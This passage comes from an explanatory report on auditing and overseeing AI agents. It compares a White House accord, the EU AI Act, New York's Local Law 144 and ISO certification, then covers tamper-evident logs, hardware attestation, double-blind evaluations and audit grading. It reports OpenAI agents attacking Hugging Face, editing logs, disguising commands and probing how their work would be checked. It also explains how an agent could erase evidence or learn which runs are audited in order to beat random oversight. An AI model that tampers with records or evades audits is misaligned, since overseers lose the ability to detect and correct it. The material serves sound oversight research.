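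**An outside auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls are working, which covers some of the testing and judging. Because the accord allows either one, very different assessments could satisfy it. An accounting firm might check that the company followed its own procedures, while a group like METR might try to get an agent past the monitor.

**An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and makes sure the company fixes what they find. This lets the checkers go to the board when executives don't want to listen. But directors are still part of the company. In 2024, OpenAI gave a board safety committee the power to delay releases, and its agents still attacked another company in 2026.

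The four layers don't cover setting the rules. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the firms under audit will help write the standards that their auditors apply. The layers also don't provide for an outsider to investigate incidents. The board committee must make sure problems get fixed, but none of the layers would have let METR examine the OpenAI safeguards that METR agreed to leave out of its investigation.

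### What the companies can decide for themselves

The accord doesn't specify who is qualified to audit a frontier developer, what makes an auditor independent, who pays or what the public can read. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An evaluator might review controls it helped design, or accept a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Customers could then mistake a favourable report on a few controls for approval of the whole system.

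Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI audits and could gain business from stricter rules on who may do them. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, also calls for rules, partly to protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Both auditors have a commercial interest, but they may still be right, because careful auditors can be undercut. In Gujarat, factories could buy a pollution report for about a quarter of what an honest one cost to produce.

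If the purchasing company made the same promises, it could hire the consultants who built its payment monitor, show them only the main bank account, send their report to a committee of directors, and publish one sentence announcing that it had passed an independent audit. It would have all four layers, but nobody outside the company would know about the second account.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, argues more broadly in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Scope is arguably a bigger problem than the auditor's qualifications, because even a very good auditor who can look at only one product will miss whatever is wrong with the others.

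### The defence of a voluntary accord

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A better argument for starting with a promise is that the accord applied as soon as the companies signed it, whereas the EU passed its AI Act in 2024 and has since postponed its main rules on high-risk systems until the end of 2027.

Researchers also don't yet agree on how to measure the risk of losing control of an AI model, as Cotra has argued. A detailed law written in September 2026 might have required poor tests for years. Companies that meet regularly can change their methods much faster than a legislature can amend a law.

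Some people who want outside audits also distrust a government regulator. Twelve days before the signing, Gadinis (2026) argued in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. An auditor who answers to politicians isn't independent either, particularly if those politicians want AI companies to move quickly. But under the accord the companies set the standards together, which isn't the independent standard-setting Gadinis wanted.

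The accord may already have done some good. Anthropic mentioned the accord in October when announcing wider access for METR, although Amodei had already promised that access in September. He signed the accord but called it only "a start".

The immature science is a good reason to be flexible about tests, but it doesn't explain why the accord has no rule on conflicts of interest. Barring a firm from auditing controls it designed doesn't require a reliable measure of misalignment, and US law has applied that principle to company accounts since Sarbanes-Oxley.

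It is also unclear who will notice if a company breaks its promise. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump suggested naming about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". Such a committee could press a company that had no auditor, but it would need to see the audit reports to judge whether the audits were any good.

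The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law, and a draft bill that could do this was already circulating in Congress. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would provide for independent verification, and its first part covers the governance of frontier AI. The text of 2 June is a discussion draft and binds nobody. If Congress takes it up, the provisions to watch are those on who chooses the verifier, who sets the scope of verification, and whether the verifier can publish without the company's consent.

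### The EU AI Act: strict duties, mostly checked by the developer

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or helps run critical infrastructure. Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so almost none of these duties would apply to the purchasing agent, however much money it handled. If the company also bought an agent to rank job applicants, the duties would apply to that agent.

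The duties for such a hiring agent were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU finalised the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that deferred them, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to hiring and the other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts.

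#### Logs, people and monitoring

Article 12 requires the developer to build the hiring agent so that it automatically records events throughout its life. The developer and the employer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 12 doesn't require the logs to be stored where the operator can't alter them. Six months may also be too short, since an applicant who suspects discrimination could easily take longer to bring a case.

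The developer must also design the agent so that people can understand its limits, override its decisions and stop it. The employer must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority. The Act calls this human oversight, but the people doing it are usually the employer's own staff. A recruiter may be able to override a bad ranking but hesitate to do so if her manager bought the agent to save time.

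The employer must monitor how the agent performs, and if the agent appears to pose a serious enough risk, must suspend it and inform the developer and the authorities. The developer must collect and analyse data on the agent's performance for as long as it is in use, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. In practice this is continuous monitoring, and it could still catch many problems, because a developer with 200 customers can spot a pattern that no single employer would see.

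#### Who declares that the system complies

Before selling the hiring agent, the developer has to show that the agent meets the Act's requirements. For nearly all the listed uses, including hiring, the developer does this itself, and no outsider has to test anything first. The developer's staff check their own quality system and technical documents, sign a declaration and put the CE mark on the product.

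Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the main exception. If the developer has fully applied official European standards, it can either assess its own system or hire an outside certifier, which the Act calls a notified body. If those standards don't exist or the developer hasn't fully applied them, it must use a notified body.

The rules for these certifiers are much better than anything in the accord. A certifier must be independent of the developer and can't have helped design the system. It can access the system's training and testing data, and if it isn't satisfied with the developer's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. The developer still usually picks the certifier, but for systems that police or immigration authorities will use, a public authority does the certifier's job.

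The case for self-assessment is mostly practical. Europe would need a large number of qualified certifiers to examine every hiring tool and credit model, and a shortage would delay good products along with bad ones. Developers who sign a false declaration also risk fines for breaching the high-risk duties, of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The threat of fines should work reasonably well for faults that eventually become visible, but less well for a hiring agent that slightly favours one group, because each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection.

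#### Incidents and the regulator's right to look

The Act separates incident handling better than the accord does. The developer must report a serious incident to the national authority, generally within 15 days, and investigate it. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has told the authority. Authorities can also demand documents and logs, and in some cases source code. These powers would help an investigator who arrived after the developer had started repairs, though the first account of the incident would still come from the developer.

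Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a developer that refuses access. METR has no such legal right of access. But the Commission's power covers models on the European market, and may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research.

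Many developers have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. Developers of the riskiest models who follow its safety chapter promise to use independent outside evaluators. They are exempt if the new model is comparable to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they look for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The second exemption could become common if few people are qualified.

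### Certifiers, accountants and bank examiners

Other professions have been supplying some of what the accord leaves out. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and companies can hire a certifier to confirm that they follow it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for those certifiers, including what they must know about AI and how they should work out the time an audit needs.

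It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard for certifiers in general, which bars them from selling consultancy on management systems and identifies their income from clients as a threat to their impartiality. National accreditation bodies can check that certifiers follow both standards, which partly answers the question of who oversees the certifiers.

The certificate covers less than many customers probably assume. The certifier examines how a company manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk reviews. The purchasing company could pass with a sound procedure for reviewing missed payments while its agent kept missing duplicates between reviews. ISO/IEC 42006 makes it more likely that the certifier is competent and free of obvious conflicts, but the certifier still audits the company's management and doesn't test the agent.

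A newer service does test agents. The AICPA, the main professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, a company that insures AI agents, are combining a SOC 2 examination with certification to AIUC-1, a standard AIUC created for agents. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a company's controls over matters such as security. AIUC-1 certification includes technical testing of the agents and retesting every quarter. Desai calls the combination a promising step but warns that better methods can't guarantee credible results if the assessors lack independence.

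Quarterly tests improve on annual ones because companies change their agents often. If someone broke the purchasing agent's three-way matching the day after a test, the agent would make about 39,000 payments before the next quarterly test, compared with 156,000 before an annual one. The company would still need its own monitor between quarterly tests. The insurance also gives AIUC a reason to find faults, since it could have to pay for them. But AIUC also wants to sell certificates, and customers can presumably use another certifier.

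American banks face stronger outside oversight. The OCC (2026), which regulates national banks, has given its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI agents in areas including payments. Examiners can consider how much harm a failure could do, and the OCC warns that a simple agent with authority to start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents. By that reasoning, the purchasing agent would deserve close attention, although the EU list leaves it out.

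The framework's 16 components include internal audit and independent challenge, and uses with more serious consequences may call for more independent validation. Most of this is advice, phrased with words such as "could" and "may". Unlike the accord, the framework is used by government examiners. A bank would have to explain its purchasing agent to them, but a furniture maker running the same agent would not.

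### New York City: a duty that few employers visibly followed

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is closer to the audit duty that critics of the accord want. It bars employers from using certain automated tools to choose between job applicants or staff seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools.

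The city defined independence, but the accord doesn't. An auditor can't have helped use, develop or distribute the tool, and can't work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor. The employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor.

The central calculation is simple. For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor works out an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group:

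impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If the hiring agent selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Under Local Law 144, the auditor calculates this ratio, but nobody has to judge whether it is acceptable. The law sets no pass mark, so the employer can publish 0.75 and keep using the agent, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

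For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than one employer in 20 had posted an audit where an applicant could find it.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer could conclude that it doesn't need an audit because its recruiters have the final say. Others may not use such tools at all. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell these employers from ones that are ignoring the law, which is what the researchers meant by "null compliance".

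In December 2025 New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforces the law. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. This was re-performance, like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, and it showed that the original check was unreliable.

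The department also relied on complaints and received only two about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about the tools, three-quarters of the calls went to the wrong place. Even a perfect helpline might have received few complaints, because applicants can't complain about software they don't know an employer is using.

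Local Law 144 is therefore weak evidence about whether independent audits reduce bias, because there were so few public audits to study. It is much better evidence that defining independence achieves little when the operator decides whether it needs an audit and nobody checks that decision. The accord avoids part of this problem because its six signatories have all accepted that they need an auditor, and they are famous enough that journalists would notice if a signatory never named one. Journalists would be less likely to notice an audit that covered very little.

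### Proposals for auditors inside and outside

Some researchers want AI developers to start by auditing themselves. Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) proposes a team that assesses the company's risk management and reports to the board, independently of senior managers. The team could find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and be a contact for whistleblowers. A December 2025 proposal covers practical choices, including what such a team should audit, how often, whether to bring in outside specialists, and how much sensitive information it needs.

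The accord's internal team could become something like an internal audit department if the board hired its head and set its budget. If the head of safety hired and paid the team instead, the team would be checking its own boss. Internal auditors would have one large advantage over METR's visitors to OpenAI, because they would be there all year and could learn how the systems work.

Under Schuett's internal audit proposal, the board would know more, but outsiders would be in much the same position as before. Internal auditors would depend on the company for their jobs, and many might hold its shares. They could tell directors about a warning that executives had ignored, but if the directors ignored it too, the public would probably hear about it only from a leak.

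In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for outside audits. The levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. At higher levels, auditors get deeper access and rely less on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

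The accord counts both a two-week review and a year of deep access as an outside assessment, which is one of its more misleading features. With a published level for each assessment, readers could tell them apart. METR's "relatively lightweight" review of Anthropic's misalignment argument would presumably rank well below its later work with near-employee access.

The levels could also mislead people if companies treated them as safety grades. A high level would mean that the auditor had strong grounds for its conclusion, even if it concluded that the company's controls are poor. No one yet knows how to perform audits reliably at the highest level. To rule out deception, an auditor needs records that the company couldn't have changed undetected, and none of the rules described here requires a company to keep them.

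The table shows who does each of the six oversight functions under four of these arrangements. The EU column is for a hiring tool, and the ISO column is for a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001.

| Function | White House accord | EU AI Act | Local Law 144 | ISO certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | The companies, jointly | Legislators, with technical detail from standards bodies | The city | Standards body; the company writes its own policies |
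| Recording events | The company | Developer and employer | No logging duty; employer or vendor normally supplies the data | The company |
| Detecting and stopping breaches | The company | Employer's staff and the developer | Not covered | The company |
| Testing the records and detectors | Internal team, then an outside auditor or evaluator | Developer; authorities can inspect | Outside auditor tests results for bias, not the records | Certifier reviews how the company manages AI |
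| Judging and reporting | Outside auditor reports to a board committee; publication undefined | Developer declares compliance; authorities can challenge it | Auditor calculates and employer publishes; no pass mark | Certifier decides whether to issue the certificate |
| Investigating incidents and confirming repairs | Internal team and board committee | Developer investigates and reports; authorities can investigate too | Not covered | The company; certifier reviews fixes to faults it found |

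## Making the operator's records checkable by outsiders

Engineers already know how to build most of the tools needed to keep records that an operator can't change unnoticed. Software can lock a record soon after an agent creates it, and a chip can certify which program wrote it. If operators can't secretly alter their records, it seems to matter much less who owns the monitoring. This is the strongest technical argument against requiring separate oversight. These tools work well against an operator that rewrites its records, but much less well against one that never records an event.

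### Fingerprints and witnesses

Operators can start by keeping the log where the agent can't reach it. During the attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents tried to edit logs on the machines they were using, but those weren't the authoritative copies, according to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026). At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts. Even an accurate separate log could be misleading, though, because some agents worked out how to disguise their commands.

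A digital signature lets outsiders detect changes to a record after it leaves the machine. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the record, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes an amount from £900 to £9,000, the check fails. But the operator usually holds the secret key, so it can alter a record and sign the new version. Signing each record separately also doesn't reveal that someone has deleted one.

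Signatures are useless if nobody checks them. OpenAI's agents started signing messages on their own message board on 13 July, after one accidentally posted under another's name. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), nineteen agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages that day, yet one agent acted on a signature it had never checked.

Outsiders can detect that an operator has deleted records, or altered and re-signed them, only if someone outside holds something the operator can't change. For the purchasing agent, software would compute a hash of each record, combine the hashes in pairs, and repeat until only one hash, called the root, remained. Changing any record changes the root. Every evening, the company would send the root to an outside witness, such as its auditor. Web browsers already rely on logs built this way to check the certificates that identify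 websites.

If an administrator deletes forty of Monday's exceptions on Tuesday, the remaining records no longer produce the root hash that the witness received on Monday evening. The auditor can check one payment in a log of 3,000 against that root using the record itself and about 12 other hashes, without recomputing the whole log. The witness learns nothing about the payments from the root alone.

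If an administrator deletes the exceptions on Monday afternoon, before the witness has received a root that covers them, the witness has nothing to compare. Sending the root every minute would leave much less time to delete records unnoticed. The witness can use the root to detect missing records but not to restore them, so the company also needs a backup that the administrator can't delete.

### Proving which program wrote the record

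A witness can't tell whether a record was false when the company made it. The company could run a second program that invents a clean history, then send the witness the root hash of that history. Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this.

One method relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of a processor. According to *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, not even the company that owns the machine can read the memory inside. The chip takes a hash of the software loaded there and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An auditor compares the hash with that of the approved program. If the key that signs the agent's records exists only inside that program, records invented by another program will fail the check.

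Getting this right is difficult. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of a system that uses such hardware to process WhatsApp messages without letting Meta, WhatsApp's owner, read them. The security firm found 28 problems, eight of them serious. Some settings loaded after the chip had taken its hash, so an insider could have changed what the system did while the attestation still looked valid. An attacker who broke in once could also have reused an old attestation indefinitely.

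Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems before launch and partly fixed four. It left eight minor ones unfixed and explained why. Trail of Bits concluded that the approach can work and that the flaws were in how Meta had built it. Someone still had to attack the system to find those flaws, so the hardware didn't remove the need for an outside examiner.

The table shows what each kind of record can reveal. The first five rows follow Ghanem and Al-Bander, who use "provider" for the company that supplies the model.

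| What goes wrong | Agent's own account | Log the agent can't edit | Signed log with outside witness | Witnessed log with hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent changes its record | Missed | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Operator rewrites the log later | Missed | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Provider rewrites the log later | Missed | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Provider invents a record before the witness receives the root | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected |
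| Attacker breaks the chip's security | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Event never enters the log | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Attestation also doesn't show that the approved program works. If the purchasing agent treats invoices "1047" and "1047-A" as different, the chip will correctly certify the program that pays both. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a safety package that shipped with most of its rules silently failing to load. Attesting to the package alone would not have caught this, so they want auditors to record which rules were running.

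### A perfect record of half the payments

The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to fix with cryptography. If the purchasing agent pays some suppliers from a second bank account that isn't connected to the log, the company can sign, witness and attest every record from the main account without revealing the second one.

Wirecard's trustee could also have signed his letters digitally. EY would then have known for certain that the false balances came from Citadelle.

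Companies sometimes have a strong reason to leave updates out of their records. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) considers a bank or insurer whose AI model keeps learning from new data. Learning improves the model, but reporting each update can trigger a review that halts it. The company therefore gains by updating the model without telling the reviewers, and a tamper-evident log of the updates it did report would show no sign of a problem. Hardware attestation could make unreported updates easier to detect if the chip's hash covered the model itself and somebody checked it whenever the model was used. But the company could still run an unreported model on another machine.

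When several agents work together, a log can be incomplete even if nobody has hidden anything. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government, explains that the reasoning behind a decision may be spread across several agents and the messages between them, so no single log contains all of it. An auditor could verify the purchasing agent's log and never learn that another agent had supplied a false delivery note.

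Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every record an audit relies on should come with a statement of its scope: whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what was left out and why. If the scope is unknown, the auditor can draw conclusions only about the observations in the record. Under this rule, the verification company would have had to mark the web readings that stopped at eight megabytes as unfinished.

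That works for honest mistakes, but a company hiding a second account can also sign a false statement of scope. To catch the lie, the auditor needs a source the company doesn't control, much as the EPA needs a second instrument in the chimney. For payments, that source is the bank. Many of an agent's other actions, such as searching customers' files, leave no outside record, so an auditor may have to inspect the systems directly to find any that the log omits.

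### Testing Gemini without seeing it

In summer 2026, Google and several partners used attested hardware to solve a different problem. An evaluator normally sends its test questions to the company whose model it is testing, and the company could then train later models on them. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model itself, but companies don't want to hand over the weights, the numbers that make a model work.

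The evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions from a safety test run by MLCommons, an industry group. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain that Google couldn't see the questions and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights.

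MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes how it worked. Google and AVERI each submitted code and had to approve the other's before anything could run. Some of the code contained trade secrets, so each side could hide small sections that used only approved functions with no network access. AVERI could approve code it couldn't read because that code couldn't send the questions out. The encrypted questions and weights entered a sealed environment on a single graphics chip, where the model answered. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

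This was progress. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had used the same software, but only with public material, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the software. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues had also built a prototype, described in *Attestable Audits*, for running safety tests inside attested hardware. It was designed for a company and an auditor that don't trust each other.

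But AVERI still had to trust Google in two ways. Rewriting all of Google's code to fit the design would have taken too much work, so AVERI agreed to run some code that it could neither inspect nor restrict to approved functions. Google's services also signed and checked the attestation, so an evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would have needed Google's help to prove it. There is no sign that Google abused this trust, but a stronger design would have an outsider verify the chip's signature.

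AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The public therefore learned that the method works but not how safe the model is. The model, Flash-Lite, was more than a year old, and Google's developer blog had described it as the fastest and cheapest in its family. The most capable models need many chips working together, and the partners plan to try a multi-chip setup next.

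The extra computing is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The partners estimated it at under 5 per cent, based on the chipmaker's measurements, and found that legal agreements and code review took most of the effort. More developers may soon have a reason to take on this work, because from January 2028 an Illinois law will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries.

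The proof covers one model in one test. It doesn't cover what an agent does after deployment or what happened while the developer was training the model. MINT Research reports that Apollo Research, a safety lab, wants outsiders to examine models partway through training, because signs of scheming could appear then and disappear from view before release. Attestation of the finished model would not reveal those earlier signs.

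AVERI took no payment for the evaluation and refuses cash from the leading AI companies, although it accepts free use of their models. Asked how to fund audits on a larger scale, Brundage suggested a shared industry fund or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". Both ideas resemble the Gujarat reform. Attested hardware can't replace them because it doesn't affect who picks the evaluator.

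### When two checkers miss the same thing

Good records still need someone to check them, and a second checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for this. If the agent misses a fault with probability pA and the auditor misses it with probability pB, then:

chance that both miss = pA pB + ρ√(pA(1 − pA) pB(1 − pB))

The symbol ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together.

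Suppose the agent and the auditor each miss 10 per cent of faults. The formula then puts the share that both miss at 0.01 + 0.09ρ, which is 1 per cent with no correlation and about 5 per cent with ρ = 0.44. Out of 1,000 duplicate invoices, the agent misses 100. An auditor whose misses were uncorrelated with the agent's would catch 90 of those, one with ρ = 0.44 would catch about 50, and one with perfect correlation would catch none.

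The 0.44 comes from the panel of nine text-scoring AI judges that amounted to about two independent votes. The effective number of votes from n judges is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which equals 2 for nine judges when ρ ≈ 0.44. At that ρ, a thousand judges would amount to fewer than two and a half independent votes. The nine judges came from seven model families, so using models from different companies reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

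People have this problem too. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson studied 27 versions of a program that different people had written independently from the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than chance would predict, probably in part because some inputs are hard for everyone.

How much extra checkers help depends on why their misses coincide. Ghanem and Al-Bander first assume that some faults fool every checker of the same kind, as a hidden instruction might fool every copy of one model. Nine correlated checkers would then miss 4.64 per cent of faults, hardly better than two. But Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, pointed out that the same data would also fit if faults varied in difficulty, in which case nine checkers would miss 0.94 per cent. Both explanations predict the same result for pairs of checkers, so researchers would have to test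 groups of three or more to tell which is right.

### Grading an audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade organisational, technical and evidence independence from 0 to 3:

| Grade | Organisational independence | Technical independence | Evidence independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model family and tools as the agent | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
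| 2 | A separate organisation that the operator hires and pays | Different model family, supplier and tools | Signed log with an outside witness |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI model, and a separate data connection | Records from attested hardware |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. The argument for this weakest-link rule is that someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to defeat only one kind of independence, for example by bribing the auditor or by giving an honest auditor false records.

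They then model audits of an agent that does the same three-way matching as the purchasing agent. The model looks at four faults the agent has missed: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note, a duplicate invoice with new payee details, an operator rewriting the exception log, and secret cooperation between the agent and an AI auditor. For each fault they multiply three things:

chance of a report = chance that the auditor catches it × chance that the auditor reports it × 1 if the records could reveal it, or 0 if not

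The chance of reporting depends on the organisational grade. It is 0 per cent for self-review, 60 per cent for an internal team, 90 per cent for an outside firm and 100 per cent for an auditor that a regulator appoints. The chance of catching a hidden instruction ranges from 9.9 per cent with the agent's own model family to 85.9 per cent with fully separate technology.

| Audit | Grades (organisational, technical, evidence) | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Worst of the four faults |
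|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, agent's model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, agent's model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, separate technology, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60% | 60% | 51.6% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate technology, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, separate technology, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90% | 90% | 77.3% |
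| Regulator's auditor, separate technology, attested records | 3, 3, 3 | 85.9% | 100% | 100% | 85.9% |

In the worst case, an internal team with separate technology does nearly six times as well as an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family. A company could therefore waste much of what it spends on an outside auditor if the auditor relies on that model family.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these percentages from inputs they chose, and they warn against treating the results as detection rates for real audits. The 5.9 per cent figure, for instance, ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent as two of the inputs vary within plausible limits.

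With the other inputs unchanged, the internal team would stay ahead as long as it reported more than about one in ten of the faults it caught. But this assumes that it reports all faults at the same rate, which is unrealistic. An internal auditor may readily report a duplicate invoice for £300 but keep quiet about a finance director who deletes exceptions, even though the deletions matter far more.

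The 90 per cent for outside firms also looks too high. Auditors in Gujarat's old system, whom the factories chose and paid, reported only about a third as many violations as the repeat measurements found. Some of those auditors had skipped the measurements altogether, so the gap isn't a direct measure of how often auditors hide faults they find, but it is still a reason to doubt auditors whom the operator pays.

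The zeros for rewritten logs result simply from the model's assumption that an auditor with ordinary logs has nothing else to compare them with. But a regulator's auditor could get the bank's records and find many of the changes without special hardware.

### Does the weakest link decide?

The rule produces some odd results. METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI would score at most 1 because it relied on OpenAI's model and logs. Those were its main weaknesses, but the investigators still discovered a great deal, and a reader who saw only the score might wrongly ignore their report.

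Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the rule on all 64 combinations of grades within their own model. Averaging the three grades gave an audit too much credit in 92 per cent of combinations, while using the lowest grade did so in 27 per cent. An average is a bad choice for anyone worried about deliberate deception, because it lets an impressive auditor make up for worthless records.

However, the lowest grade wasn't clearly the best rule. Multiplying the three grades gave too much credit in only 16 per cent of combinations, although it gave too little credit more often. The lowest grade, the average and the product were about equally good at ranking audits by their worst-case results. If self-review had even a 20 per cent chance of producing a report, the average would rank audits better than the lowest grade.

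Audits with the same overall grade can also differ greatly. The internal team with separate technology and the regulator's auditor with ordinary logs both get a 1, but the worst-case result is 51.6 per cent for the internal team and 0 per cent for the regulator's auditor. The internal team also beats an audit with a 2 in every category, which scores 45.8 per cent. A law that required a 2 in every category would therefore reject the better audit, at least in this model.

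A 2 for organisation and a 2 for evidence measure different things, so there is no reason to expect them to be equally protective. The lowest grade is a useful warning about where to look, but regulators shouldn't use it as a pass mark. Audit reports should give all three grades.

### Three hundred payments

Sampling lets an outsider draw a firm conclusion without examining every record. Suppose the auditor picks 300 of the purchasing agent's 156,000 payments at random, compares each with records obtained directly from the bank, and finds no discrepancies. If 1 per cent of all the payments were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is no more than about 1 per cent.

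A quick way to get this figure is to divide 3 by the sample size. One discrepancy among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

A 1 per cent error rate would still mean 1,560 wrong payments, worth up to £15.6 million if each was at the agent's £10,000 limit. The sample would probably also miss rare fraud, so the company still needs continuous monitoring.

The 1 per cent limit applies only to payments on the list from which the sample is drawn. If the operator supplies that list and leaves out the second account, the 300 payments show only that the main account is fine. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it couldn't include any of the missing payments. The auditor should build the list from the bank's records. If the second account is at another bank, the auditor can look for transfers that fund it.

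The auditor should also draw the sample only after the witness has the root of the company's log. Otherwise, a company that learned which payments the auditor had chosen could alter those 300 records.

### Audits that an agent can see coming

An agent may also try to hide its behaviour from random checks. In the economics working paper *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (October 2026), Gans and Holden model an agent that can misbehave and spend effort on covering it up. They find that rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't learn in advance whether it will be audited, and the penalty can be as large as necessary.

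A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Cheating pays off if:

gain from cheating − cost of hiding it > chance of an audit × chance that the audit finds it × penalty

Suppose an agent gains 10 points by cheating and loses none by hiding it. The operator audits 1 per cent of runs, and each audit has a 50 per cent chance of finding the cheating. A penalty of 2,000 points would then cancel the gain on average. An employee couldn't pay a penalty 200 times the gain, but a developer can set a penalty of almost any size when training an AI model.

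Now suppose the agent can give up 3 points to erase all the evidence. The audit then finds nothing, so the right-hand side is zero and the agent still gains 7 points. Larger penalties and more audits make no difference, but a log the agent can't tamper with does, because it keeps the chance of detection above zero.

Advance warning does similar damage. If the agent can give up 2 points to find out whether a run will be audited, it can limit its cheating to unaudited runs. To make that unprofitable, the operator would have to audit at least 80 per cent of runs, whatever the penalty. Rare audits with severe penalties therefore depend most on secrecy.

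More auditing can also make the remaining violations harder to find. Gans and Holden show that agents that aren't deterred put more effort into hiding, so the share that gets caught can fall. If a manager's dashboard shows fewer breaches after checks increase, the manager can't assume that fewer occurred.

Gans and Holden apply this to the attack on Hugging Face and conclude that the evidence held up well, but that the penalty and the secrecy were problems. The agents expected to be disqualified, which meant they would lose at most the credit for the task. Many had tasks they couldn't solve honestly, and stopping earned no credit either, so they had nothing to lose. They also thought OpenAI had decided in advance how it would check their work, which gave them a reason to find out, though the check they were trying to defeat didn't exist. Gans and Holden suggest giving agents some credit for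 stopping when a task is impossible, which is probably easier than catching them afterwards.

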